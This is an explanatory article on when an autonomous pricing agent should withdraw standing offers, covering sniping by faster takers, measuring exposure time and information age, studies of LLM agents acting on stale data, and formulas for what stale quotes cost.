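# When an Autonomous Agent Should Withdraw Its Standing Offers

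## Standing offers and how they go stale

A standing offer is a commitment to trade on stated terms that other people may accept until it expires or is withdrawn. Examples include the price quoted for a share on an exchange, a bookmaker's odds, and the price per request that a company publishes for its API, the interface through which other people's programs order its services. Whoever posts the offer is the maker, and whoever accepts it is the taker. Because the maker sets the terms in advance and the taker chooses when to accept, the taker can wait until the terms have become wrong.

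Standing offers become wrong because most makers base their prices on some outside value, called the reference price, such as what the same share costs on a bigger exchange or what a supplier charges. If the reference price moves and the offer stays where it was, the offer is stale, and anyone may still accept it until the maker notices. An autonomous agent (a program that sets its own prices without a person approving each one) usually notices by reading a data feed, which it does only at intervals.

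A maker could avoid the problem by pricing each request afresh instead of posting offers, but many customers want to deal now, at a price they can already see. A share dealer posts a price at which it will buy, the bid, and a higher price at which it will sell, the ask. Benston and Hagerman, who studied the gap between the two, called the spread, describe the dealer's product as an immediate exchange in place of a delayed one. Customers pay the spread to avoid waiting.

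*Order flow composition and trading costs in a dynamic limit order market* (Foucault, 1999) models this bargain. In its simplest case, suppose a share is always worth $10.00, but half of traders have private reasons to value it at $10.30 and the other half value it at $9.70. Traders arrive one at a time, and each either accepts an offer left by the previous trader or leaves offers for the next one. If the market is very unlikely to close before the next trader arrives, the bid settles at $9.90 and the ask at $10.10. A trader who values the share at $10.30 gains 20 cents for certain by accepting the ask. Bidding $9.90 instead could gain 40 cents, but the next trader is a seller only half the time, so the two choices are worth the same on average. A seller who asked for more than $10.10 would therefore find no buyer. Makers earn something here even though the share's value never changes and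 their offers cannot go stale.

### How an order book works

Exchanges collect standing offers in an order book. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2020), a study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes how the book works. The basic unit is the limit order, an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity at a given price or better. If the exchange can match a new order with offers already in the book, the trade happens at the older offer's price. Any unfilled quantity goes into the book as a new standing offer.

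In one example, the book holds offers to sell 100 shares at 12.34 and 200 at 12.35. A trader sends an order to buy 600 at up to 12.35. The trader gets all 300 shares on offer, and the unfilled 300 become a new bid at 12.35 that a later seller can accept. The trader is therefore a taker for half of the order and a maker for the other half. When several offers compete, the one with the best price is filled first, and among offers at the same price, the oldest is filled first.

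Makers may cancel or change their offers at any time, but a cancellation is just another message that the exchange has to process. The matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, handles the messages for each stock one at a time, roughly in the order they arrive. If an acceptance arrives before the cancellation, the trade stands and the maker receives a reply that it was too late to cancel.

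Some makers have long cancelled their offers after a fixed time. In *Notes for a Contingent Claims Theory of Limit Order Markets*, Lehmann (2005) recalls visiting the owner of a trading system in the early 1990s. The system cancelled every limit order that had gone two minutes without a trade, because the specialist, the dealer in charge of trading in a share, earned a commission only on orders that stayed in the book longer than that. The rule was not aimed at stale prices, but it must have limited how stale an offer could get.

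### A stale offer and a faster taker

For example, a share might trade on two exchanges, a large one and a small one. It costs $10.00 on the large exchange, and a maker on the small one offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.01. A big buyer arrives on the large exchange and the price jumps to $10.06. Nothing has happened yet on the small exchange, where the maker's offer still stands at $10.01.

A taker with a fast connection sees the jump and sends an order for all 1,000 shares. The maker sees it a few thousandths of a second later and sends a cancellation, but the order arrives first. The maker has now sold for $10.01 what it could have sold for about $10.06, losing 5 cents a share, or $50. The taker can sell the shares on the large exchange and keep most of that $50. It can make this profit without luck or any view about the company, as long as its order arrives before the cancellation.

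Traders call this sniping, or picking off, and economists call it latency arbitrage (latency means delay). *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), a revised version of the London study, defines latency arbitrage as a profit opportunity so mechanical and obvious that capturing it depends mostly on speed.

Measuring sniping requires records of failed attempts, but public order-book records contain only the trades and cancellations that succeeded. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill therefore obtained the London Stock Exchange's message logs, which include failed attempts, for 43 trading days in 2015. The logs held about 2.2 billion messages covering the 350 largest listed companies. A typical share among the largest 100 had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner was most often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was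 worth about £2, far less than the $50 above. In about a fifth of races the price had moved against the winner one second later, so sniping also brings some losses.

Smaller participants lose disproportionately in races. The six most active firms did about 80% of the taking and supplied about 42% of the offers taken, while everyone else did 20% of the taking and supplied 58%. Speed explains much of this, but even a fast maker is not safe. If ten firms with identical equipment, one of them the maker, see the news at the same instant, the exchange still has to put their messages in some order. Nine of the ten are trying to trade, so the maker's cancellation comes first only about one time in ten.

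In the model of Aquilina and colleagues, a slow maker loses every race but can still break even, because competition among the fast firms produces a spread just wide enough to cover its losses. This is mildly encouraging for an agent that will never be the quickest party in its market, since ordinary customers may pay enough to cover what it loses by being slow.

### Why an offer is an option given away

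An option is a right, but not a duty, to trade at a fixed price, called the strike. A call is the right to buy and a put is the right to sell. Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread*, pointed out that a maker who posts a bid and an ask in effect gives takers one of each. The ask is a call because takers may buy at that price, and the bid is a put because they may sell at that price.

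In the sniping episode above, the maker's offer was a call on 1,000 shares with a strike of $10.01, and the taker exercised it when the shares were worth $10.06. If the price had dropped to $9.95 instead, no sniper would have bought at $10.01. An ordinary customer might still have done so, to the maker's benefit, but nobody would have hurried. Because takers rush to accept offers that have become too generous and mostly ignore those that have become too expensive, an offer is more likely to trade when it has become mispriced at the maker's expense. Foucault calls this a winner's curse.

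The holder of an option can always do nothing, so an option is never worth less than zero, and it is worth something as long as the price might move in the holder's favor. Buyers on an options exchange pay for that value, but anyone who hears a market maker's quote gets the option for free. Wei (1994) points out in *Anticipations of Foreign Exchange Volatility and Bid-Ask Spreads* that quoting, taken alone, is therefore a loss to the maker. The maker has to cover that loss with money from customers who trade for reasons of their own and accept the spread as the price of convenience. In Copeland and Galai's theory, the maker chooses the spread that maximizes the difference between what it earns from those customers and what it loses to other traders.

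Two things make an option more valuable: bigger price swings and more time. The theory therefore implies that spreads should widen when the reference price is jumpy, and Wei checked this on the pound, the mark, the yen and the Swiss franc against the dollar between 1983 and 1990. He inferred how much movement traders expected from the prices of currency options. Spreads were wider when traders expected more movement in all four currencies, though the link was statistically weak for the franc, and the effect was smaller than his option formula predicted. (Wei's formula values the options a little differently from Copeland and Galai's, so this is a test of the general idea more than of their model.)

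An automated maker that checks its reference price every 30 seconds has written a longer option than one that checks every second, even if both post the same price.

The comparison with options is loose in places. Lehmann notes that takers pay a sort of premium, the distance between the offer and the middle of the spread, but only if they accept. In the example that was 1 cent, and a price move of less than a cent would have attracted no sniper. He also notes that the expiry date is uncertain, because most limit orders last until the maker cancels. Every potential taker holds the option until one of them uses it. Most importantly here, someone who sells an ordinary option cannot call it back, whereas a maker on an exchange can withdraw an offer that nobody has yet accepted, and a withdrawal rule determines when to do so.

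### Secret knowledge and slow reactions

Copeland and Galai considered takers who know more than the maker, as did Glosten and Milgrom (1985) in *Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*. Glosten and Milgrom showed that even if a dealer had no running costs and competition kept its profit at zero, it would still have to charge a spread, because any customer who agrees to trade may be acting on information the dealer lacks. The dealer loses money to well-informed customers and has to recover it from everyone else.

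The maker on the small exchange had a different problem. It read the public price on the large exchange slightly too late. Foucault's model isolates this case. At each step the value of the asset goes up or down by a fixed amount with equal probability. Every trader sees the new value, and no trader has private information. Each offer stays open for one step, and its maker cannot revise it. Foucault chose that assumption as the simplest way to represent that real makers do not watch the market continuously. Makers in the model still lose to takers when the value moves against them, and they protect themselves by asking for better prices when the value moves in larger steps. That makes accepting an offer more expensive, so more traders post offers instead, and a smaller share of those offers is accepted.

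The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a taker has inside knowledge of a company's results, the agent gains nothing by reading its data feed more often, since the knowledge is not in the feed. It can instead charge everybody more or trade smaller amounts. If a taker is merely quicker, the agent could read the same information, and it can prevent the loss by reading it sooner or withdrawing in time. An intermediate case is a spectator in a stadium who bets against a bookmaker watching a delayed broadcast. What the spectator knows is public, but only to people who are there. For a withdrawal rule, the spectator counts as a fast taker, since the bookmaker will have the same information within seconds and can refuse bets until then.

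### An agent that sells GPU-hours

The same problem arises outside stock exchanges. Suppose an agent sells GPU-hours (hours of use of a graphics processor of the kind that runs AI models) through an API at $2.10 each and buys them wholesale at $2.00. The agent uses the wholesale price as its reference price and checks it every 30 seconds. Each minute, one ordinary customer buys one GPU-hour through the API. These customers have work to run and do not follow the wholesale market.

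A bot reads the same wholesale price every second, and whenever the agent's offer is below that price, it buys 20 hours to resell. The bot gets the price from the same source as the agent but checks it thirty times as often.

For most of the day this arrangement harms nobody, because the wholesale price stays under $2.10 and the bot has no reason to buy. The danger is that the wholesale price jumps above $2.10 just after the agent takes a reading. Until the next reading, the agent keeps selling at a price it would never have chosen had it known about the jump, which the bot is likely to detect within a second.

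The agent could take its offer down whenever it suspects such a jump, but between readings it does not know whether its price is right. It knows only how old its last reading is, and perhaps that the market has been volatile. If it withdraws the offer and the price has not jumped, it turns away ordinary buyers who would have paid a fair price, and if it does this often they may stop coming. If it leaves the offer up and the price has jumped, the bot takes 20 hours at a loss to the agent. Which mistake costs more depends on how often and how far the wholesale price jumps, and for given numbers there is a break-even point. Whoever designs the agent has to decide when no offer is better than one that may be wrong.

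## Measuring how late the agent learns of a change

The agent that sells GPU-hours reads the wholesale price every 30 seconds, but its own price can be more than 30 seconds out of date because the agent also needs time to decide on a response and put it into force. A withdrawal rule has to start from the exposure time, which runs from the observation behind an offer to the moment when someone can accept it.

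### Five timestamps

The designer can work out the exposure time from five timestamps: when the price changed at the source, when the news reached the agent, when the agent decided what to do, when it sent its instruction, and when the instruction took effect at the venue (here the agent's own API). For example, if the wholesale price jumps from $2.00 to $2.20 at noon while the agent is offering hours at $2.10, the agent is exposed from noon until its instruction takes effect.

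| Moment | Clock time | Seconds since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price changes | 12:00:00.0 | 0.0 |
| Agent's next reading arrives | 12:00:18.0 | 18.0 |
| Agent decides to withdraw | 12:00:22.5 | 22.5 |
| Agent sends the withdrawal | 12:00:22.6 | 22.6 |
| API stops selling at $2.10 | 12:00:23.0 | 23.0 |

The offer was wrong for 23 seconds, and for 18 of those seconds the agent had no signal to react to. Timing only the last step, the request to the API, would have given 0.4 seconds.

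The exposure time was 35 seconds rather than 23, because the $2.10 offer rested on a reading from 11:59:48 and anyone could accept it until 12:00:23. The offer would have been mispriced for all 35 seconds if the jump had come just after that reading, and for only 5 if it had come just before the next one. A jump is equally likely at any moment between the two readings, so the average is 20 seconds.

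*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) similarly splits an exchange round trip into the trader's decision time, the trip to the matching engine, the engine's processing and publication, and the trip back. The split is useful because each part needs a different fix. Reading more often would shorten the 18 seconds above but not the 4.5 seconds of deciding.

The moment an instruction takes effect is the easiest to get wrong, since the instruction can reach the venue and still wait there. Aquilina and colleagues found that in about 4% of the London races, the winning message had reached the exchange slightly later than the first losing one. Messages pass through parallel gateways before they reach the matching engine, and the time this takes varies slightly.

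### Why the slowest cases matter more than the average

Suppose the quickest bot needs 10 seconds to react to a price jump. An agent that always corrects its offer in 2 seconds never loses to this bot. Another agent takes 1 second nineteen times in twenty and 21 seconds once in twenty. It also averages 2 seconds, but it loses to the bot on one jump in twenty.

Very long delays are probably more common than a designer would guess from a few tests. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a study of a navigation system in which a slow model advises a fast planner, describes network delay as heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve.

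Long delays also tend to come at the worst time, when a price has just jumped. Everyone sends messages to the same servers at once, and an exchange has to handle the messages for each share one by one, so a queue forms. Aquilina and colleagues mention the flash crash in US Treasury bonds on October 15, 2014, in which such backlogs seem to have played a part.

The designer should record the delay that only one reading in a hundred exceeds, with a separate figure for volatile periods. The log should also include readings that time out, with the full time until the next successful reading, because omitting them would leave out the longest delays.

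### Clock error

Subtracting one timestamp from another gives the correct delay only if the two clocks agree. If the agent's clock runs 200 milliseconds behind the source's, a true delay of 300 milliseconds appears in the log as 100. If it runs 400 milliseconds behind, the delay appears as minus 100, which at least reveals the fault. Errors that leave a plausible positive number are worse because they are likely to go unnoticed.

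The London study avoided this problem because one hardware clock timestamped every message at the outer edge of the exchange's network. That clock may have drifted a little over the day, but the drift affected every message in a race equally, so the gaps between messages are accurate to about a microsecond (a millionth of a second).

An agent usually cannot timestamp messages at another party's system. It can send an instruction, watch for the result on the public feed, and time the round trip on its own clock. The agent cannot tell from this how long each direction took, but if the designer assumes that half the time went each way, the error is at most half the round trip.

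An error of a tenth of a second hardly matters for the GPU agent, with its 35 seconds, but it would make the measurements useless for a firm that loses races by 10 microseconds.

### Age of information

An agent can have a fast connection and still work from old data. Engineers who study communication networks use a measure that captures this, called age of information, which Kaul, Yates and Gruteser introduced in 2012. As *Privacy Leakage in Discrete Time Updating Systems* (2022) writes it, the age at time $t$ is

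$$A(t) = t - u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the time at which the source generated the freshest update that has arrived so far. The age grows by one second every second and drops when a newer update comes in.

Suppose the GPU wholesaler refreshes its published price only once a minute. The agent's request takes 50 milliseconds, but the price it returns may be nearly a minute old, and asking more often would not make it fresher.

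American share prices offer a real case. Traders can buy a direct feed from each exchange or rely on a consolidated feed that merges the quotes of all of them. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) compares the two: quotes reached direct subscribers some tens of microseconds after the exchange issued them, but took about 1,128 microseconds to appear on the consolidated feed in a sample from 2015 and 2016. (The consolidated feed has become faster since.)

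The designer also has to find out what the source's timestamp records. Some sources stamp a price when they publish it, so a price published late looks fresh. One check is to follow the same price through two sources and see which changes first, and how much earlier.

Irregular readings raise the average age even if their number stays the same. If the agent reads exactly every 30 seconds, its latest reading is on average 15 seconds old (leaving out the time for deciding and sending). If the gaps alternate between 10 and 50 seconds, the average gap is still 30 seconds, but five-sixths of the day falls into the long gaps and the average age is 21.7 seconds. In general, if $T$ is the gap between readings and $E$ stands for an average, the average age at a random moment is

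$$\frac{E[T^2]}{2\,E[T]}.$$

Squaring $T$ gives long gaps extra weight, so *Information Latency* (2026) concludes that neither the average delay nor the average update frequency is enough to judge an information source.

An old price does no harm if the true price has not moved. Maatouk and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed the age of incorrect information, which counts only the time the receiver's belief has been wrong. In the noon episode the offer reached an age of 35 seconds but was wrong for 23 seconds. The agent can work out how long an offer was wrong only afterwards, so a live withdrawal rule has to use the age.

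The designer should sample the age at random times, not only when someone accepts the offer. Takers choose when to trade, so ages measured only at trades are biased. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), a study of makers on a blockchain with twelve-second slots, faces this problem in estimating the cost of staleness. It uses the slots that the network missed, which made quotes staler by accident.

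### Only the delay relative to rivals decides who wins

A maker is safe only if it can cancel before the fastest taker can act. Even a delay of 50 microseconds is too long if one taker needs only 40. The bot in the GPU market reads the price every second, so an agent that cut its delay from 23 seconds to 3 would still lose to it at nearly every price jump, although the bot would have less time for repeat purchases.

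Makers seldom know how fast their rivals are, but their own records contain some evidence. When someone accepts a stale offer, the time since the reference price moved shows how quickly that taker can act. When a cancellation arrives too late, the length of the delay shows how much faster the maker needed to be. An agent should therefore log its failed cancellations, which a designer might otherwise dismiss as harmless errors.

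Public data do not contain this evidence for a whole market because they leave out failed attempts. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) measured gaps of a few microseconds between transactions in the public feed of the Chicago futures exchange CME, but could offer races only as the leading hypothesis.

Aquilina and colleagues, whose London data included failed messages, counted a race when at least two participants sent messages for the same share at the same price, at least one message succeeded, at least one failed, and the second message came too soon to be a reaction to the first. They set the cutoff at the time the exchange took to answer the first message (typically about 150 microseconds) plus 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction to such an answer that they could find, up to a maximum of 500 microseconds.

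A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of London's hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, too many to be coincidence. If messages arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would fall within 500 microseconds of each other. The winner's lead was most often 5 to 10 microseconds, with a median of 46 and a mean of 79, so a long tail of larger leads again raises the mean above the typical value.

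For a typical FTSE 100 share, the races lasted 0.043 seconds a day in total, and about a fifth of all trading volume took place in them. Takers won about 90% of the races, and cancellations won the remaining 10%. The winners' profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one percent) of all trading volume, or 0.53 excluding the volume traded in the races. That is £42 to £53 on a million pounds of trading. The average spread was only a little over 3 basis points, and the study estimates that trading would cost 17% less without these races.

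The 90% figure is weaker evidence about the speed of cancellations than it seems. In the first 500 microseconds of an average race, participants sent 3.07 attempts to take and 0.40 to cancel. Cancellations were about 12% of the messages and won about 10% of the races, roughly their share. Most makers lost because they had no cancellation in the race.

The definition of a race also leaves out some relevant cases. It excludes those where a maker cancels early enough that nobody tries to take the offer, and those where a lone taker picks off an offer several milliseconds before the maker's cancellation arrives. The data are from 2015, and the fastest firms have become faster since.

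Still, a maker outside the small group of very fast firms should expect that a cancellation sent in response to public news will usually come too late. A slow agent that wants to avoid sniping has to withdraw before the news, based on a warning sign or a schedule, or set terms that let it afford the losses.

### Agents that think before they act

Trading programs in London react in millionths of a second, whereas an agent running on a large language model needs seconds or minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed fifteen academic trading systems built on such models and found that the model's processing time delayed all of them. TradingAgents, the most widely used framework, took more than four minutes to decide, compared with less than a tenth of a second for ordinary algorithmic trading.

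The delay adds up when an agent works in steps. *S-Bus* (2026), which deals with agents that share data, considers an agent that acts on something it read fifteen steps earlier. At an average of 5.4 seconds a step, that information is 81 seconds old. It would be older after a run of slow steps, though the paper presents 81 seconds as the worst case.

In computer security, the underlying problem has long been called time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. For example, a program checks that a file is safe, but an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for the same problem in AI agents. Their test set, TOCTOU-Bench, consists of 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from an existing benchmark. They judged by hand that in 56 of these tasks an agent would read something early on and later act as if it could not have changed.

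They then tested three defenses on an agent running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of plans with such a gap only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor detected at best 25% of the risky sequences, and 14% when it had to judge the agent's own plans. Combining the check and the action into one tool shortened the gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 in the messaging tasks. With all three defenses together, the share of executed runs that contained a gap fell from 12% to 8%.

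If all 66 tasks ran, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, too few to say much about the combination. Also, these percentages count openings an attacker could use, not successful attacks.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine pages built for the study and five real websites. While the agent was planning, some pages moved a button or covered it with an advertisement, some changed a price or stock level, and some let a login code expire. Three agents, which pick out page elements by name instead of clicking at a position on the screen, coped with moving buttons. No agent coped with changing data or expiring codes. In one test, the agents were told to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less, and all ten bought it even though the price had risen from $500 to $700 during planning.

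Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor to one of the ten, a sample agent from OpenAI. The monitor records changes to the page while the agent plans. Just before the agent acts, the monitor checks for recorded changes, and if there are any, it stops the agent and alerts the user. Over ten runs of each case, the share of cases in which the agent fell for a change dropped from 100% to 0%. Instructing the agent to beware of page updates had no effect. The gap left between the check and the action was 0.13 seconds, compared with a planning time of around 10 seconds.

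The result is strong, but the test favored the monitor. The change in each test case mattered, so a monitor that stops at almost any change was bound to do well. On ordinary websites, where advertisements reload constantly, it would also stop the agent unnecessarily, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared two guards on database operations. One blocks an action whenever the record has changed, and the other blocks it only if the conditions for the action no longer hold. Both stopped every harmful change that the conditions covered. The guard that reacted to any change also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe, while the guard that tested the conditions blocked none. However, the guard that tested the conditions missed all five extra hazards that its conditions did not cover.

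Their most useful result for measuring exposure time concerns a guard that compares the current version of a record with the version the agent saw. When the guard relied on the model to state which version it had seen, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because some models gave the wrong version number. (The models were small, and one gave the wrong number in 44% of its proposals.) When the surrounding software kept track of the version, there were no unsafe changes. Likewise, the software around an agent should record when each price arrived, so that the model never has to recall it.

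A check just before acting helps an agent making an immediate purchase more than one posting a standing offer, because the offer stays open while the price information behind it gets older. The GPU agent could verify the wholesale price a tenth of a second before posting and still be relying on a price half a minute old just before its next reading.

### Thinking longer in a world that keeps moving

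Two studies from the autumn of 2026 measured the effect of thinking time by running the same tasks with the clock stopped and with it running. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, gave agents five small tasks on a changing screen, with 100 trials for each setting. In one task, the agent had to act on a trading signal that reversed after two seconds. The agent succeeded every time when the screen waited for it, and every time when it saw the changing screen but its original answer still counted. When the reversal counted, it failed every time, even though it answered before the deadline.

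Starting again with fresh information can make matters worse. In another task, the agent had to click on a drifting balloon. When the balloon drifted slowly, the agent's original click hit it in all 100 trials. When the agent noticed the movement and restarted its model, it missed in all 100, because the second round of thinking took several more seconds. The agent succeeded when it kept its decision to click and had a small program update the position at the last moment, which took about a thousandth of a second.

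A seller could do the equivalent by letting the model choose a margin and having a simple program add it to the latest wholesale price. Updating a number does not help, however, if the right decision itself has changed, as with the trading signal. Chen and Wang also had to write a separate update rule for each task, and their tasks were very simple.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 180 tasks in six video games, including Snake and Tetris. It distinguishes response latency, the wait for the model's answer, from action age, the time from the observation until the action takes effect, including any wait for the game's next step. Action age matches exposure time more closely.

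OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol needed about 19 seconds per answer, while Jev, a model that only scores the options it is given, needed about half a second. When the games paused while the models thought, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone was not enough, since several models as quick as Jev did much worse and none of the thirteen models tested averaged more than 16.62.

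Pan and colleagues got the best results by dividing the work. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections and wrote short instructions. Jev then played alone with these instructions, and its average rose to 24.19. A maker could try the same division, with a slow model writing the withdrawal rule in quiet hours and a fast program applying it. However, the slow model in the games could return to any saved moment and try a different move, which is not possible in a market.

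## Calculating what a stale offer costs

Once the designer knows how long an offer stays exposed, the next step is to compare what the agent loses to snipers with what it earns from ordinary customers. Leaving the offer up makes sense as long as the earnings are larger, that is, as long as

(rate of ordinary trades) × (margin) > (rate of jumps) × (chance of losing the race) × (expected loss beyond the margin).

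Both sides are amounts of money per hour. The margin is the gap between the offer and the reference price. A jump causes a loss only if it moves the reference price past the offer. The loss is the amount by which the jump exceeds the margin, multiplied by the quantity the sniper takes.

For the agent that sells GPU-hours at $2.10, the left side is $6 an hour, from one customer a minute at a margin of 10 cents. Suppose the wholesale price sometimes jumps from $2.00 to $2.40. The bot buys 20 GPU-hours at $2.10, and the agent has to buy them at $2.40, so it loses 30 cents on each, or $6 per jump. The bot is so much quicker that the chance of losing the race is practically 1, so the agent breaks even at one jump an hour. If it keeps its offer up, it makes $3 an hour with a jump every two hours and loses $6 an hour with two jumps an hour.

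The calculation includes only upward jumps because the agent only sells. A maker that posts both a bid and an ask can lose on jumps in either direction.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the bot buys only once. If it bought another 20 hours every second until the agent corrected its price, which takes 20 seconds on average, it would get 400 hours and the agent would lose $120. The break-even point would then be one jump in 20 hours. A limit on how much the agent sells between readings would prevent most of that loss. If the bot does buy only once, reading the wholesale price every 10 seconds instead of every 30 saves almost nothing, because the bot has usually bought before the next reading.

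The same comparison works for a single minute. Suppose the wholesaler revises its prices at noon, and the agent estimates a 20% chance of a jump to $2.40. In that minute the agent expects to earn 10 cents and lose $1.20, so it should withdraw the offer. With these figures, it should do so whenever the chance of a jump in the next minute is above 1 in 60.

That threshold is too low if customers who find no offer go elsewhere for good. If one in ten leaves, and each would have bought another 100 hours at a margin of 10 cents, turning away a customer costs $1.10 on average instead of 10 cents. The agent should then keep its offer open until the chance of a jump in the next minute reaches about 18%. This threshold depends heavily on the share of customers who leave for good, which few designers will know.

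Gao and Wang (2018), in *Optimal Market Making in the Presence of Latency*, prove a version of the condition for shares whose spread is nearly always one tick, the smallest price step an exchange allows. In their model the price moves one tick at a time, and the best offer to sell is half a tick above the middle of the spread. If a small customer accepts the offer and the price doesn't move, the maker earns half a tick. If a wave of buying pushes the price up through the offer, the maker has sold for half a tick less than the new middle price. The gain and loss are equal, so if small customers accept the offer no more often than the price jumps through it, no quoting strategy has a positive expected profit and the best policy is to post nothing. Delay adds to the losses because offers the maker wants to cancel stay in the book longer.

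### Why customers pay the whole sniping loss

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, use the same comparison to work out what spread competition will produce. The paper is best known for proposing that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent auctions, such as one every tenth of a second, but the spread equation comes from its model of the continuous market. In that model, everyone can see the value of a share, which jumps from time to time, and ordinary investors arrive at random to buy or sell one unit. One of $N$ equally fast trading firms, the maker, posts a bid and an ask while the others wait to snipe. After a jump they all race, and the maker cancels in time with probability $1/N$.

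Let $s$ be the half-spread (the distance from the share's value to the bid or the ask), $J$ the size of a jump, and $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_J$ the rates at which investors and jumps arrive. The total that snipers could win per unit of time is

$$L(s) = \lambda_J \cdot \Pr(J > s) \cdot E[\,J - s \mid J > s\,].$$

The maker earns $\lambda_I s$ from investors and loses $\frac{N-1}{N}L(s)$ to snipers. Each sniper wins $\frac{1}{N}L(s)$. Any firm can switch between the two roles, so in equilibrium they must pay equally well:

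$$\lambda_I s - \frac{N-1}{N}L(s) = \frac{1}{N}L(s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda_I s = L(s).$$

The spread doesn't depend on the number of firms. The spread a fast maker charges investors has to cover both what it loses when other firms win the race and the chance to snipe that it gives up by posting offers.

If ten equally fast firms compete for a $6 prize once an hour, the maker loses $5.40 an hour on average, and each of the nine snipers makes 60 cents. If ordinary customers brought in $5.40 an hour, the maker would earn nothing and would do better as a sniper. A firm will keep posting offers only if customers bring in $6 an hour, which leaves the maker with 60 cents too.

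The same spread explains why the slow maker in the model of Aquilina and colleagues breaks even. Its customers bring in exactly the full $6 an hour that it loses. Being slow costs it only the 60 cents that a fast firm earns in either role. Fast firms may not keep their 60 cents, because Budish and colleagues show that if firms have to pay for speed, they enter the race until equipment costs use up the whole prize.

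An agent could use the equation to set its price. If the jumps are to $2.40 and a bot buys 20 hours each time, a margin of 10 cents covers one jump an hour, 20 cents covers three and 30 cents covers nine. These figures hold if customers still buy one GPU-hour a minute at $2.30.

### Prices that move all the time

Many reference prices seldom jump but move a little almost constantly. The expected loss then depends directly on the exposure time, because a price has more time to wander away from the offer. If price changes over $h$ seconds follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{h}$, the expected loss beyond the half-spread $s$ is

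$$A_h(s) = 2\sigma\sqrt{h}\,\bigl[\varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\bigr], \qquad z = \frac{s}{\sigma\sqrt{h}},$$

where $z$ is the half-spread measured in standard deviations of the price change, $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of it. The formula assumes a taker who sees the new price, buys if it has risen by more than $s$, sells if it has fallen by more than $s$, and otherwise does nothing. It averages the taker's profit over all possible price changes. The 2 is there because the maker can lose in both directions, so an agent that only sells bears half the amount. In the language of options, this is the combined value of the call and the put that the maker gives away, with the exposure time as their lifetime.

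As an example, take an asset that trades around the clock with an annual volatility of 60%, meaning that the standard deviation of its price change over a year is about 60%. Spread over the 31.5 million seconds of a year, that is 1.07 basis points after one second, and it grows with the square root of the time. With a half-spread of 2 basis points, the formula gives these losses per unit traded:

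| Exposure time | Typical move (basis points) | Chance that the move exceeds 2 basis points | Expected loss (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.1 | 6% | 0.03 |
| 4 seconds | 2.1 | 35% | 0.4 |
| 12 seconds | 3.7 | 59% | 1.4 |
| 30 seconds | 5.9 | 73% | 2.9 |
| 2 minutes | 11.7 | 86% | 7.5 |

Leaving an offer exposed for twelve seconds instead of one causes more than 50 times the loss, because the maker loses money only when the price moves by more than the half-spread. Within one second the price seldom moves that far, and when it does, the move exceeds the half-spread by only 0.4 basis points on average. Within twelve seconds it moves that far about ten times as often, and the average excess is nearly six times as large.

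The effect fades once the typical move is much larger than the half-spread. Quadrupling the exposure from 30 seconds to two minutes multiplies the loss by only about 2.5. In this example the typical move equals the half-spread after 3.5 seconds, so an agent that cuts its exposure from 12 seconds to 3 avoids most of its loss, while cutting it from 120 seconds to 100 avoids little.

The formula gives the loss from one chance to trade, and a maker that updates more often may give snipers more chances. If a sniper took the same quantity after every one-second update, it would gain about 0.3 basis points over twelve seconds, far less than the 1.4 from a single twelve-second exposure. But if the maker charged no spread, the maker would lose about 10 basis points with one-second updates and only 3 with the single exposure. An agent with a very thin margin cannot count on faster updates to reduce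 its total losses.

### Makers that can never withdraw

Some makers cannot withdraw their offers, and their losses show what a withdrawal rule is worth. Jia and Yu (2026), in *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain*, describe automated pools, or automated market makers. A pool is a program on a blockchain that holds tokens people deposit in return for a share of the trading fees, and it prices every trade by a formula. In September 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began allowing such pools to trade American shares in token form, under temporary exemptions.

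A common pricing formula for trading pools keeps the product of the pool's two reserves constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 200,000 USDC, a token worth one dollar. The pool's price is then $2,000 per ether. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that such a price changes only when somebody trades. If ether jumps to $2,100 elsewhere, the pool keeps offering it at $2,000 until an arbitrageur (a trader who profits from price differences) arrives. Ignoring fees, the arbitrageur buys 2.41 ether for $4,939, which raises the pool's price to $2,100. That ether is worth $5,061 elsewhere, so the depositors have lost $122. A jump to $2,200 would have cost them $476, about four times as much, because the pool would have sold about twice as much ether at about twice the loss per unit.

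Researchers call this loss-versus-rebalancing because they measure it against a trader who makes the same trades at the outside price. *Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026) restates the classical result from Milionis and colleagues (2022) that a pool with equal weights, like the one above, loses $\sigma^2/8$ of its value per year, where $\sigma$ is the annual volatility. At 60% volatility, that is 4.5% a year.

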